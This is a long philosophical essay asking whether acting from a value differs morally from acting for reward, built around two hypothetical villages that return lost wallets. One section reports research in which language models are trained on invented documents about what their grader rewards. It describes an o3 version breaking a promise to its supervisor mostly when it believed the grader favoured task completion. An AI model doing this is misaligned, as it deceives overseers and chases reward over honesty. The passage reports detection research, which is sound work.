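# Holding a Value and Expecting a Reward: Is There a Moral Difference When Conduct Is the Same?

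## What is the difference between holding a value and expecting a reward for acting on it?

People who care about others tend to treat them better than people who don't. But sometimes a person who acts from conviction and a person who acts for gain do exactly the same thing, and then it is unclear whether any moral difference remains between them. Philosophers have argued about why people help one another at least since Plato's *Republic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* recounts. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that people give things away only with a view to some good for themselves. Joseph Butler and David Hume, among others, thought that people sometimes want good things for others for their own sake. That dispute is about which motives people have. If both kinds exist, a separate question is whether the motive matters when the conduct is the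 same.

Suppose there are two villages of ten people each, and everyone in both who finds a lost wallet returns it to the owner with the money still inside. People in the first village, the committed group, do this because they care about the owner, who is probably upset and may need the money soon. People in the second, the reward-led group, do it because they expect a reward. A reward here means any benefit the finder gets from returning the wallet, such as cash, a good name among the neighbours or a place in heaven, and it includes escaping a penalty.

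The two villages keep the motives apart so that one can compare them, but in real places they are often mixed. In Tokyo, people handed in about ¥4.5 billion of lost cash in a single year, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Lost & Found Property System*. About ¥3.2 billion went back to the owners and about ¥590 million went to finders as a reward. The city government credits the high rate of return partly to the thought that the owner must be distressed and partly to worry about what other people would think. Many finders presumably have both thoughts.

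### Holding a value

In *Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (2025) repeats a deliberately minimal definition of valuing from his earlier work. On this definition, a person "at least thinly values" something at a given time if and only if, at that time, she has a positive motivational attitude toward it and believes it to be good. Mele uses the definition only to specify what he means by the word, not as a theory of what values are.

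Valuing an action requires both thinking it good and feeling drawn to do it. Sayre-McCord and Smith propose much the same two conditions in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* and argue that neither is enough alone. A villager who agrees that returning wallets is good but feels no pull to return one only has an opinion about wallets. A villager who feels the pull but regards it as a silly weakness doesn't value returning them either.

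The belief condition awkwardly excludes some decent people from the committed group. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him makes things worse. Sayre-McCord and Smith think that Huck acts freely and responds to good reasons, namely the humanity he shares with Jim. Yet by their definition, Huck doesn't value what he is doing. Unlike Huck, the committed villagers both care about the owner and think it good that the owner gets the wallet back.

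But Mele's definition does not distinguish the villages. A reward-led villager has a positive attitude toward returning wallets because he expects a reward. He may well also believe that returning them is good, if only because it is good for him, and he would then meet both conditions. Unlike someone who holds the value, though, he wants the wallet returned only as a means to something else. The definition therefore needs to say that holding a value means being moved towards something for its own sake and believing that it is good.

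The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains what it means to want something "for its own sake" through practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together produce another desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best espresso is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental. A chain of instrumental desires can't go back forever or in a circle, so people must have some desires that don't depend on what satisfying them would lead to. These are ultimate desires, and to have one is to want something for its own sake.

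A reward-led villager wants money, believes that owners pay finders, and so wants to get the wallet to its owner. A committed villager wants the owner to stop worrying, believes that having the wallet back would do it, and so also wants to get the wallet to its owner. Both want to return the wallet as a means to something else, and from there on their reasoning and actions are the same. They differ only in their ultimate aim, since one wants money and the other wants the owner to be all right.

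Care for the owner is the simplest value that could place someone in the committed group, but other values could too. Suppose a villager cares above all about being honest. For her, returning the wallet is an instance of honesty rather than a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls wanting something on these grounds a "realizer desire." Her motive is also not altruistic in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* distinguishes someone who returns a borrowed book on time simply to keep a promise, which is a moral motive, from someone who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it, which is an altruistic one.

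Even knowing that a villager wants the owner to be happy doesn't quite settle which village she belongs to. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett points out that desires differ not only in their objects but also in their "targets", the people for whose sake we have them. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Similarly, a reward-led villager may sincerely want the owner to be happy because happy owners tip better.

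People can want something both for its own sake and for what it brings them. The entry on desire describes a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. His desire still counts as intrinsic because part of it is for the child's sake. By that standard, a villager who cares about the owner and also looks forward to the tip holds the value. For simplicity, the example excludes such villagers. Nobody in the committed group is seeking a reward, and everyone in the reward-led group cares about the owner only as a source of one.

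### What "predicted reward" can mean

Holding a value contrasts mainly with expecting a reward and acting for it. Someone who acts for a reward includes it in her reasoning, and without it she would see no reason to act. People also speak of predictable rewards in two looser senses, neither of which implies that a person acts for the reward.

A person can come to hold a value that she first acted on for a reward. Suppose a villager's parents gave her a coin every time she handed in something she had found. She is now forty, nobody has given her a coin in decades, and she never thinks about the coins. She hands things in because she hates the idea of someone going through every pocket for the third time. The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adult motives are very often like this. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a workman who can't bring himself to do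 a slipshod job, although neither his security nor anyone's praise depends on careful work any longer. It also describes a reluctant mother who first looks after her child for fear of the neighbours and the law and ends up devoted to it. In each case a means has become an end, and the remaining tie to the old motive is, in Allport's phrase, "historical, not functional".

Allport's evidence is mixed. Besides everyday examples, he cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and often kept it up when full, and factory workers who kept to a faster pace after special incentives ended. These findings show that conduct can outlast the reward that started it, but not that a value has replaced the reward, since a rat presumably doesn't judge whether its habit is good. A villager who returned wallets purely out of habit would belong to neither group.

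There is also some disagreement about whether past rewards make a desire less altruistic. Piccinini and Schulz, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, say that a desire for other people's good is still altruistic if it was learned through reward, but only in a "non-classical" way. Their reason is that the person has the desire only because she once benefited from having it. By the definition above, the woman who was rewarded with coins as a child belongs to the committed group, because she wants the owner to be all right, thinks that is good, and isn't seeking anything for herself.

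The other loose sense concerns what an onlooker can foresee. In Japan, a finder who reports lost property in time may claim between 5% and 20% of its value from the owner, according to the Ehime Prefectural Police. Anyone who sees a finder walk into a Japanese police station can therefore predict that a reward is available, whatever the finder has in mind. German law goes further in separating the reward from the motive. Section 657 of the German Civil Code, in the English text of LawEuro's *Title 11. Promise of a reward*, requires anyone who publicly promises a reward for an act to pay whoever performs it, even if that person did not act to get the reward.

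The finder may know that she will receive a tenth of the money and still return the wallet for the owner's sake. Similarly, a person who looks back on a good deed with pleasure need not have done it for the pleasure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism. Describing the reward-led group as "expecting a reward" is therefore shorthand for expecting a reward and acting to get it.

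### How alike the conduct is

"They behave in the same way" is also less precise than it sounds. Here, "identical conduct" means the same actual record of acts. Suppose people lost fifty wallets in each village last year and got all fifty back. The two villages' conduct is identical in this sense.

Two people with the same record of conduct can still differ a good deal, because a record depends on which situations happened to come up. The University of Michigan describes a field experiment in 40 countries in which researchers handed in supposedly lost wallets to see whether anyone would report them. People reported 40% of the wallets that held no money, 51% of those with a small amount and 72% of those with a large sum. Someone who saw only the results for the wallets with large sums would have greatly overestimated how often people report empty ones.

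A stronger claim is that the villages would act alike in all likely situations, including when the wallet is nearly empty, when the owner is a stranger, and when the finder is alone on the road at night. This could easily be true. If the reward-led villagers are convinced that owners always pay and neighbours always find out, they will return those wallets too. Sayre-McCord and Smith similarly distinguish a desire that has lasted from one that would last under pressure. A desire, like a habit of returning wallets, may have lasted only because nothing tested it.

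The strongest claim is that the two groups would act alike in every possible situation. That includes a situation in which a reward-led villager is certain that nobody will ever pay, thank, notice or punish him. If he would return the wallet even then, it is hard to see in what sense he does it for a reward. The most widely held theory of desire, which the entry on desire calls action-based, adds to the difficulty. On that theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Two people who would act alike in every possible situation, whatever they believed about the consequences, would then have the same desires, so the two villages would not differ in motive. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure or to attention, so on those theories the two groups might still differ in what gladdens them or in what they keep thinking about. Anyone who relies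 on sameness in every possible situation has to say which theory of desire makes that sameness compatible with a difference in motive.

### Where a moral difference could lie

With the same actual record on both sides, a moral difference between the villages could still lie in any of four places:

- The acts. Certain facts make an act right, such as that it relieves someone's worry, and the question is whether the motive is ever among them. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who deals honestly because honesty is good for business, is the classic case.
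- The agents' credit. Philosophers call the credit that a person earns for a right act, because of the motive behind it, moral worth.
- What other people receive. Both sets of owners get their wallets back with every coin inside. The owners in the committed village may get something more, such as the finder's concern, though it is debatable whether that is worth anything to an owner who never learns of it.
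- Reliability. Fifty wallets returned last year leave it open what will happen to the fifty-first.

Someone can see a difference in one of these places and deny it in the others. For example, they can consistently think that both villages do the right thing but only one earns any credit for it. A person can also earn some credit for an act that was wrong. The entry on altruism mentions a person who tries to help another but is mistaken about what would help, so there is something admirable in her motive even though she ought not to have acted as she did.

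Someone who holds a value isn't necessarily more reliable than someone who expects a reward, either. Sayre-McCord and Smith remark that voters want politicians with stable desires for the policies the voters support, and that employers want staff with stable desires to do the job well. But a desire for money can also be very stable. If reliability were the only difference, a traveller who often loses things would have a practical reason to prefer the committed village, but no obvious complaint against anyone in the other.

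### Where the value came from

Mele's definition, even with "for its own sake" added, concerns what a person wants and believes at a particular time, not how the committed villagers came to care about owners. A villager may have come to care by thinking hard about other people's losses. Or the village elders may have drilled the concern into her before she could assess it or consent to it, in which case it is an installed value. Her concern could be equally sincere either way. Sayre-McCord and Smith allow that a belief may be stable because of brainwashing and still be the person's own, in the sense that it is characteristic of her, though they add that this doesn't settle whether she ought to have it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that if a person is wholeheartedly behind what he wants, and the desire fits with the rest of his mind, then as far as his responsibility goes "it really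 does not matter how he got that way". Mele thinks that it sometimes does matter, chiefly because of imagined cases in which manipulators replace a person's values overnight. How a person acquired a value is also a separate question from whether she expects a reward, since elders can instil concern for others without paying anyone, and can also bring up a child to care only about money.

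## Is the difference real, and how could anyone detect it?

Comparing the two villages only makes sense if people could live in the first, committed one, and psychological egoism implies that nobody could. *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May 2011) describes egoism as, roughly, the thesis that everything people do on purpose is ultimately for some benefit to themselves. If that is true, the villager who seems to care about the owner is after something for herself, perhaps without realising it, and the villages differ only in which rewards people seek.

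The thesis has a long history. La Rochefoucauld called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain", a line that the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) presents as the orthodox Western answer. Bernard Mandeville thought that a man who catches a baby about to fall into the fire does so to spare himself the pain of watching it fall. According to *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991), psychologists long assumed something similar about all helping. The thesis also matters for politics. If egoists are right, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the only way to get people to help each other is to give them a selfish reason. John Stuart Mill, an egoist as well as a utilitarian, accordingly favoured a variety of manipulative social interventions.

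A person's desire can be about someone else. If a villager wants the owner to stop worrying, the desire is her own, but it is about the owner's state of mind. One common argument for egoism, that people always act for themselves because they always do what they most want to do, is therefore mistaken.

### Pleasure in helping

A better argument starts from the fact that helping often feels good, so perhaps the villager returns the wallet to get that feeling. Joseph Butler answered this argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He thought this kind of pleasure generally comes from getting something one already wanted, as when a hungry person enjoys a meal. The villager enjoys seeing the owner's relief because she wanted the owner to be relieved, and she wouldn't have enjoyed it if she had been indifferent. So the pleasure can't fully explain her wish, since the wish had to be there first.

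Butler's reply doesn't refute egoism, though. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out that a person might have the earlier wish for the sake of pleasure or some other benefit. A reward-led villager also wants the owner to be happy, because happy owners tip, and he is pleased when he sees the owner smile. His pleasure depends on a prior wish, as Butler said, but the wish is only a means to the tip. Butler does show that enjoying a good deed is no evidence of selfishness, because people who care about others would enjoy it too.

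The economist James Andreoni put concern for others and the pleasure of giving into a single model in 1989 and 1990. He wanted to explain donations to charity, and he supposed that a donor's satisfaction depends on three quantities:

*U* = *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*)

Here *x* is what the donor keeps to spend on herself, *G* is the total the charity receives from everyone, and *g* is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about *G* and doesn't mind whose money it is. Someone who gives purely for the "warm glow" cares about *g* and would be just as happy if the charity wasted the money. Andreoni thought most donors were somewhere in between. The model makes a testable prediction. If the government taxes a pure altruist a dollar and passes it to her charity, she will give a dollar less, since the charity is no worse off. A donor who likes the glow will cut her gift by less, because paying tax doesn't feel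 like giving.

Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, used an experiment that removes the altruist's reason to give. Each of 960 online participants received $2, as did a charity they chose. For every cent a participant gave, the experimenters contributed a cent less, so the charity always ended up with $2. In Andreoni's notation, the participant chose *g* to maximise *U*(2 − *g*, 2, *g*). A pure altruist should give nothing, and could send the money to the charity afterwards, when it would make a difference. Yet in the basic version about 52% gave something, and the average gift was 25 cents, even though all the participants had passed a short quiz on the rules.

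So something besides the charity's income moved about half of them. It is less clear that this was a reward, because a utility function describes what someone prefers but not why. The term *g* in the formula means only that a person likes to give more, other things being equal. She might want a pleasant feeling, or she might think that people ought to do their part and want to do hers, like the villager who returns wallets because she values honesty. When Grossman and Levy asked participants to explain their decisions, 199 of the comments fell under altruistic reasons or support for the charity. Some of those participants had presumably forgotten that their gift added nothing.

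### Wanting something and learning to want it

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire can seem to support egoism even more. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder argues that wanting something for its own sake consists in one's brain treating it as a reward. When things go better than expected, certain brain cells release dopamine, and this signal strengthens the habits and associations that came just before. On Schroeder's view, a person wants owners to get their wallets back if her brain uses the thought of this happening to help produce that signal.

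But Schroeder uses "reward" as a technical term for whatever drives a particular kind of learning, whether or not it benefits the agent. It could be a stranger's relief. The theory is about how a brain comes to desire something, which can be anything. The villager doesn't want the dopamine, which she may never have heard of.

The same point applies to how people learn their values. The coins the villager got as a child may explain why she now cares about owners, but they aren't what she cares about. Similarly, people evolved a liking for sugar because it was scarce and kept their ancestors alive, but people who eat a third doughnut aren't doing it to survive. In *Why humans might help strangers*, Raihani and Bshary (2015) likewise distinguish what makes helping feel rewarding to the helper from why natural selection favoured people who felt that way. Perhaps it favoured them because helpers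 tended to get help in return, but a man who carries a stranger's pram down the stairs need not expect anything for it.

A child who gets a coin for every wallet she hands in could grow up caring about the owners or about the coins, and as long as the coins keep coming, she will hand in every wallet either way. We can't tell from the training which she learned to care about, so someone has to test her to find out.

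### Giving people a way out

Watching more of the same conduct won't tell the villages apart. A test has to change the expected reward while leaving the other person's need the same. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a man who volunteers at a charity, possibly to impress a date. The organisers could assign the date to another site and see whether the man still turns up. Mao and colleagues add that someone who carries on regardless may be insensitive to drawbacks in everything he does, so it helps to see how he behaves when nothing moral is at stake. Withdrawing a reward may change a person's motives as well as reveal them.

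The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades on tests of this kind. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) had 44 female students watch another young woman, Elaine, apparently receive a series of electric shocks. Elaine was visibly suffering, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. The experimenters varied how much empathy the students felt by telling some that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own and others that they were very different. They also varied how easily a student could escape watching. Students with an easy escape had already seen all they had to see, while those with a hard escape would have to keep watching if they refused.

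The reasoning is simple. Suppose a student helps because Elaine's distress is upsetting her, as Mandeville would have said. If she can leave, she has a much cheaper remedy than an electric shock. If she wants Elaine's pain to stop, leaving does nothing for her. These were the shares who agreed to swap:

| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
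| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the low-empathy students left when they could, as Mandeville would predict, but most of the high-empathy students stayed and took the shocks. Each cell had only eleven students, so the apparent drop from 91% to 82% is one person. (The teaching site Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023) gives 62% for the low-empathy students with a hard escape, but no whole number of students out of eleven gives that percentage.) The gap between 18% and 91% is much too large to dismiss that way. In-Mind magazine's *Altruism: Myth or Reality?* reports that psychologists have run more than half a dozen experiments on the same logic.

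Scanlan (2024), in *Empathy*, lists two egoist explanations besides relief from distress. People who feel empathy may expect a special punishment, such as guilt, if they don't help, or a special reward, such as pride, if they do. The easy escape doesn't rule these out, because a student can leave the room and still feel guilty about not helping Elaine.

Batson and colleagues tried to test both suggestions in 1988. To test for guilt, they gave people a good excuse for refusing, such as that most others had refused. People who felt a lot of empathy still tended to help. To test for pride, they told some people who had expected to help that the other person's trouble was already over. Those who felt empathy were about as pleased as people who had solved the problem themselves, whereas someone who wanted to feel proud of helping should have been disappointed. The same test works for the wallets.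 If a villager runs back for a wallet she saw on the road and finds that a neighbour has already returned it, she will be glad if she cares about the owner and annoyed if she was counting on the tip.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. The conditions that produce empathy also make people feel that they and the other person overlap, so that in helping her they are in a sense helping themselves. Once Cialdini's team took this feeling of "oneness" into account, empathy no longer predicted how willing people were to help. This is a problem for Batson's claim that empathy in particular motivates helping, but less of a problem for altruism, because feeling close to someone is a familiar way of coming to care about her for her own sake. A student who literally confused herself with Elaine would also have no selfish reason to swap places, since she would believe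 she was getting the shocks either way.

An egoist can always propose another hidden reward, so no experiment will settle the argument. But each proposal has to explain why people pass up an easy exit, keep helping when they have an excuse not to, and don't mind who gets the credit. The simpler explanation is that some of them want the other person to be all right. People like those in the committed village could therefore exist. Batson's experiments don't show how many such people there are, and they concern a feeling that experimenters produced in an afternoon. Holding a value also requires believing that its object is good, and nobody asked the students whether they believed that.

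### Wanting to seem fair

Batson also produced some of the best evidence on the other side. Sie's *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015) describes a series of studies in which participants divided two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task was easy and came with a raffle ticket for a chance to win $30, while the other was dull and came with nothing. The stranger would never learn that anyone had made a choice. Sixteen of 20 participants took the better task. Afterwards, they rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who gave the better task away rated theirs at 8.4.

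In the next version, the experimenters provided a coin and mentioned that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance. Half of the participants tossed the coin. About 90% of them ended up with the better task, when a fair coin would have given it to about 50%, so some had evidently ignored the result. Yet as a group, those who tossed the coin rated their choice at 7.11, against 3.56 for those who didn't.

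Batson's team then labelled the sides of the coin, in case participants had confused them, but the results stayed the same. Next they hung a mirror in the room, expecting people to find it harder to ignore their own standards when they could see themselves. With the mirror there, participants no longer won more often than chance. Batson concluded that many people want to appear moral, to themselves as well as to others, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

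Sie thinks this is too harsh. People don't normally owe strangers an equal share of their luck. Someone who bends down to help with spilled groceries and spots a bracelet needn't toss a coin with whoever arrives a moment later. By bringing up fairness, the experimenters may have got participants to endorse a rule that they don't follow in ordinary life and don't need to. This is a good defense of the participants who just took the better task, but a weaker one of those who tossed the coin and ignored it, since they had chosen the procedure themselves. The groups were small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the studies give reason not to settle the question by asking people why they acted, because the participants who cheated with the coin rated themselves higher than those who openly took the better task, 5.56 against 3.89.

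### Pictures of eyes

If people behave well partly to look good, a hint that someone is watching should make them behave better. Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported in 2005 that even crude images of eyes had this effect, although participants knew they were anonymous. Nettle (2013) took this to suggest that people have automatic mechanisms for detecting a gaze, and that an image can set these off. In the best-known follow-up, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and a colleague put pictures above the honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid more for their drinks when the pictures showed eyes than when they showed flowers.

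Later results have been mixed:

- Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, gave 388 people online 50 cents each to share with a stranger. People who saw eyes gave 15 cents on average, people who saw no image gave 17, and people who saw flowers gave 19.
- Francey and Bergmüller (2012), in *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, left rubbish on bus-stop benches in Geneva. Eyes made no significant difference to whether people cleared it up, but those who did so spent about twice as long on it when there were eyes above the bench.
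- Grossman and Levy showed some of their participants a video of real eyes. The share who gave didn't rise significantly, but the average gift went up from 25 cents to about 33.
- Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, ran two online bargaining studies and found no consistent effect.

Pooling the studies hasn't settled whether images of eyes change behaviour. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, by Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, found no evidence that the images make people more generous. One of its two analyses covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to the British Psychological Society. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, by Wang, Wang and Chen, combined 91 articles on a wider range of behaviour and found a small positive effect. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, by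 Keith Dear and colleagues, looked only at bad behaviour, such as littering, and reported that the images reduced it by 35%.

Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, accepts that the laboratory results haven't replicated reliably but defends the coffee room result. People in a laboratory already know that an experimenter is watching, so a photograph of eyes adds little. In the coffee room, nobody knew about the experiment, few real people were around and most people were underpaying. Nettle doesn't know of any failed replication under those conditions. That seems fair, but it means that the effect, if real, is narrow.

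Pictures of eyes are a poor way to tell the villages apart anyway. A person who ignores them may still care a great deal about her reputation, since a picture can't reveal what she did to anyone. A person who responds to them may not be seeking esteem, since the picture might just remind her of something she already believes, as the mirror seems to have done for the people with the coin. A better test is to change whether other people can actually see what someone does. Raihani and Bshary mention a study of church collections in which people gave less when they put their money into closed bags than when they put it into open baskets.

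### Changing what a language model believes

Researchers have the same problem with language models, but unlike Batson, they can copy the subject, give each copy a different belief about what brings a reward, and see what the copies do.

Companies train many of these models by reinforcement learning. An automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model might do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

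The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and someone else, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party likes and never show a model acting on it. They then gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy does what it believes the grader prefers, the two copies will behave differently.

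The two parties must want opposite things for the test to be informative. In early trials the researchers changed the model's belief about only one party, and they learned little because the model inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Similarly, a committed villager who heard that the council pays extra for wallets returned in an envelope might start using envelopes because she assumed that owners liked them. But if she knew that owners hate envelopes and used one anyway, her choice would be hard to explain except by the money.

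The most striking results come from o3, a reasoning model made by OpenAI. The researchers compared early and late versions from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish the job without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version could keep its word, but like a reward-led villager, it did so largely according to what it thought the grader would reward.

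The evidence that this tendency grows with training is limited, since it comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. When the researchers tested their method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the model trained to please users put users ahead of the grader. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model that merely learned through reward can reliably earn high scores without having any concept of reward. They count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

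Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, studied the problem of the child with the coins, where two lessons fit the same training. They showed a model up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always pick a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. The model then had to predict the user's choice with the styles swapped, between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that is fair. Across nine models and about 105,000 trials, the predictions followed the value rather than the style only 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Showing more examples didn't help, and telling the models to go by the value raised the figure only to 33%.

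The models were predicting someone else's choices, so this doesn't show that they hold shallow values themselves. It also isn't obvious that they were wrong, because the value and the manner of speech had fitted the user's choices equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. In a related check, people predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so their score isn't comparable with the models'. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Still, the study shows how easily a learner can behave perfectly throughout its training and learn something its teacher didn't intend.

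### If no situation would separate them

All of these tests depend on finding a situation in which the two motives lead to different acts. If the villages would act the same way in every possible situation, is there still a fact about which village has which motive?

A behaviourist would say the difference isn't real. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to give someone's motive is to say how she tends to act in various circumstances, not to report a hidden event that caused her to act. On that view, as on the action-based theory of desire, the two villages have the same motives, and the labels "committed" and "reward-led" don't mark any difference between them.

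Hilary Putnam's best-known reply to behaviourism, *Brains and Behavior* (1963), describes a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, however much something hurts. Putnam then imagines people who won't even admit to being in pain and pretend not to know what the word means. They still feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone. If this story makes sense, being in pain can't be the same thing as tending to behave in a certain way. Putnam supposes that scientists might one day detect the pain anyway, by learning to read these people's unspoken thoughts from waves given off by their brains.

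The reply doesn't obviously carry over to rewards. A pain can exist without making anyone act, but a hope of reward is a man's motive only if it makes him act, and here he would return the wallet even without it.

The hope could still be what moves him to act, even if he has another motive in reserve. A hospital with a backup generator keeps its lights on when the mains supply fails, but until then its power comes from the mains. Similarly, a villager might return wallets for the money, but if he ever lost all hope of money, concern for the owner would take over at once. His neighbour might act out of concern the whole time. They would do the same thing in every possible situation, yet they would have different motives for what they do now. A neuroscientist might be able to tell which motive each was acting on, just as an electrician could trace the hospital's wiring. If even their brains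 worked in the same way, it would be hard to say what the difference was.

So Putnam seems to be right about motives as well as pain, provided that a motive is part of what produces an act. But the case is very strange, because real people who act for money don't all have a perfect substitute waiting, and the students who left Elaine to her shocks plainly didn't. In this case, anything that depends on how people would act in other situations, as friendship arguably does, would also be the same in both villages. Anyone who still sees a moral difference between the villages has to locate it entirely in the villagers' motives, where no owner would ever encounter it.

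## Does the motive change whether an act is right, or only the credit due for it?

If the two villages do differ in motive, that might make the reward-led villagers' acts less right. Philosophers usually discuss this using the example of a shopkeeper. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant describes one who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. He is honest only because overcharging is bad for business where there is plenty of trade. He does what duty requires, but "merely with a selfish view".

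In the other standard example, from *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that someone who saves a person from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) disputes both halves of what students often learn, that Kantians care about motives and utilitarians only about results. Kant never denies that the shopkeeper does the right thing, and Mill says that a motive makes a great difference to what we should think of the person, though none to the morality of the act. Both would therefore agree that the villagers were right to return all hundred wallets, and that this doesn't settle what to think of the villagers.

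Mill and Kant differ over why motives matter. For Mill, a motive matters especially as a sign of a lasting disposition, which is likely to lead to more useful or harmful acts. For Kant, a good will is good in itself, even if it achieves nothing. Kahn argues in *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth* that acting from duty has special worth for Kant because it is an instance of good willing, and only a good will is good unconditionally. If someone could prove that the reward-led villagers would always return a wallet, Mill would lose much of his reason for thinking less of them, but Kant would keep his main reason.

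### When a motive seems to change the act

The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies gave Mill a counterexample. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. It seems odd to call that rescue morally right. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than his motive, because pulling the man out is only the first step of a longer and much worse act. On this view, what a person intends to do affects whether the act is right, but the feeling that makes him want to do it does not.

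The line between intention and motive isn't always clear, and *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (Dancy, 2000) discusses several ways of reading Mill's reply. But the distinction is clear enough when someone returns a lost wallet. If a man returns it to find out where the owner lives so that he can burgle the house, his plan includes a burglary. A villager who returns it for a reward plans only to give the wallet back and receive a tip, so nobody would have a reason to stop him.

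The philosopher T. M. Scanlon draws a more general distinction in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) between whether an act is permissible and what it means. People ask whether an act is permissible when they are deciding what to do. A villager who wonders whether she may keep a wallet needs to think about the owner. Examining her own motives wouldn't help, since she can't choose them on the spot. If a bad motive made it wrong to return the wallet, a man who noticed that he only wanted the tip would have to keep the wallet from its owner.

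The meaning of an act, in Scanlon's sense, is the significance that the agent's reasons for doing it have for the people involved. An owner who learns that the finder of her wallet thought only of the tip may feel differently about him, though she can hardly complain about getting it back. In his work on friendship and similar goods, Philip Pettit takes up the further question of whether she has missed out on something.

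Scanlon allows that motives sometimes affect permissibility indirectly. Suppose a reward-led villager hands over the wallet and says, "I was so worried about you." He is lying, though a committed villager could say the same words truthfully. So two people can appear to do the same thing when only one of them does wrong. But the reward-led villager's wrong is in deceiving the owner about his motive. He would have done nothing wrong if he had just handed over the wallet and hoped for a reward.

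### Who earns the credit

The motive matters more obviously to moral worth, the credit an agent earns for a right act. Arpaly imagines two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely on her accountant's advice. Their gifts are equally desirable, but the donors don't deserve the same praise.

According to one theory, a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is right. The theory comes from Kant, and its recent defenders include Barbara Herman and Paulina Sliwa. Velleman illustrates it with two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One does so to attract customers. The other would prefer to shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth.

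Kant denies moral worth to acts done from sympathy as well as those done for profit. He puts the motive of sympathetic people who take pleasure in spreading joy on a level with the love of honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Such a person's act has genuine moral worth only if he has lost all feeling for others, perhaps through grief, and still helps because it is his duty. By this standard, a committed villager who returns a wallet purely out of sympathy does nothing of greater moral worth than a neighbour who does it for a good name. Kant would therefore distinguish between committed villagers who act from duty and those who act from sympathy, rather than between the two villages.

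Isserow (2018), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, sets out Herman and Sliwa's argument for tying moral credit to the desire to do what is right. In Herman's example, someone sees an artist struggling to lift her painting outside a museum and rushes over to help. Herman thinks a person acting on a simple desire to help would have been just as likely to help a struggling art thief. In Sliwa's example, Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to save the friend from embarrassment. The same motive might have led Jean to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend if that had been the only way to prevent the embarrassment. A person who wants to do what is right at least has an interest in whether her act is right.

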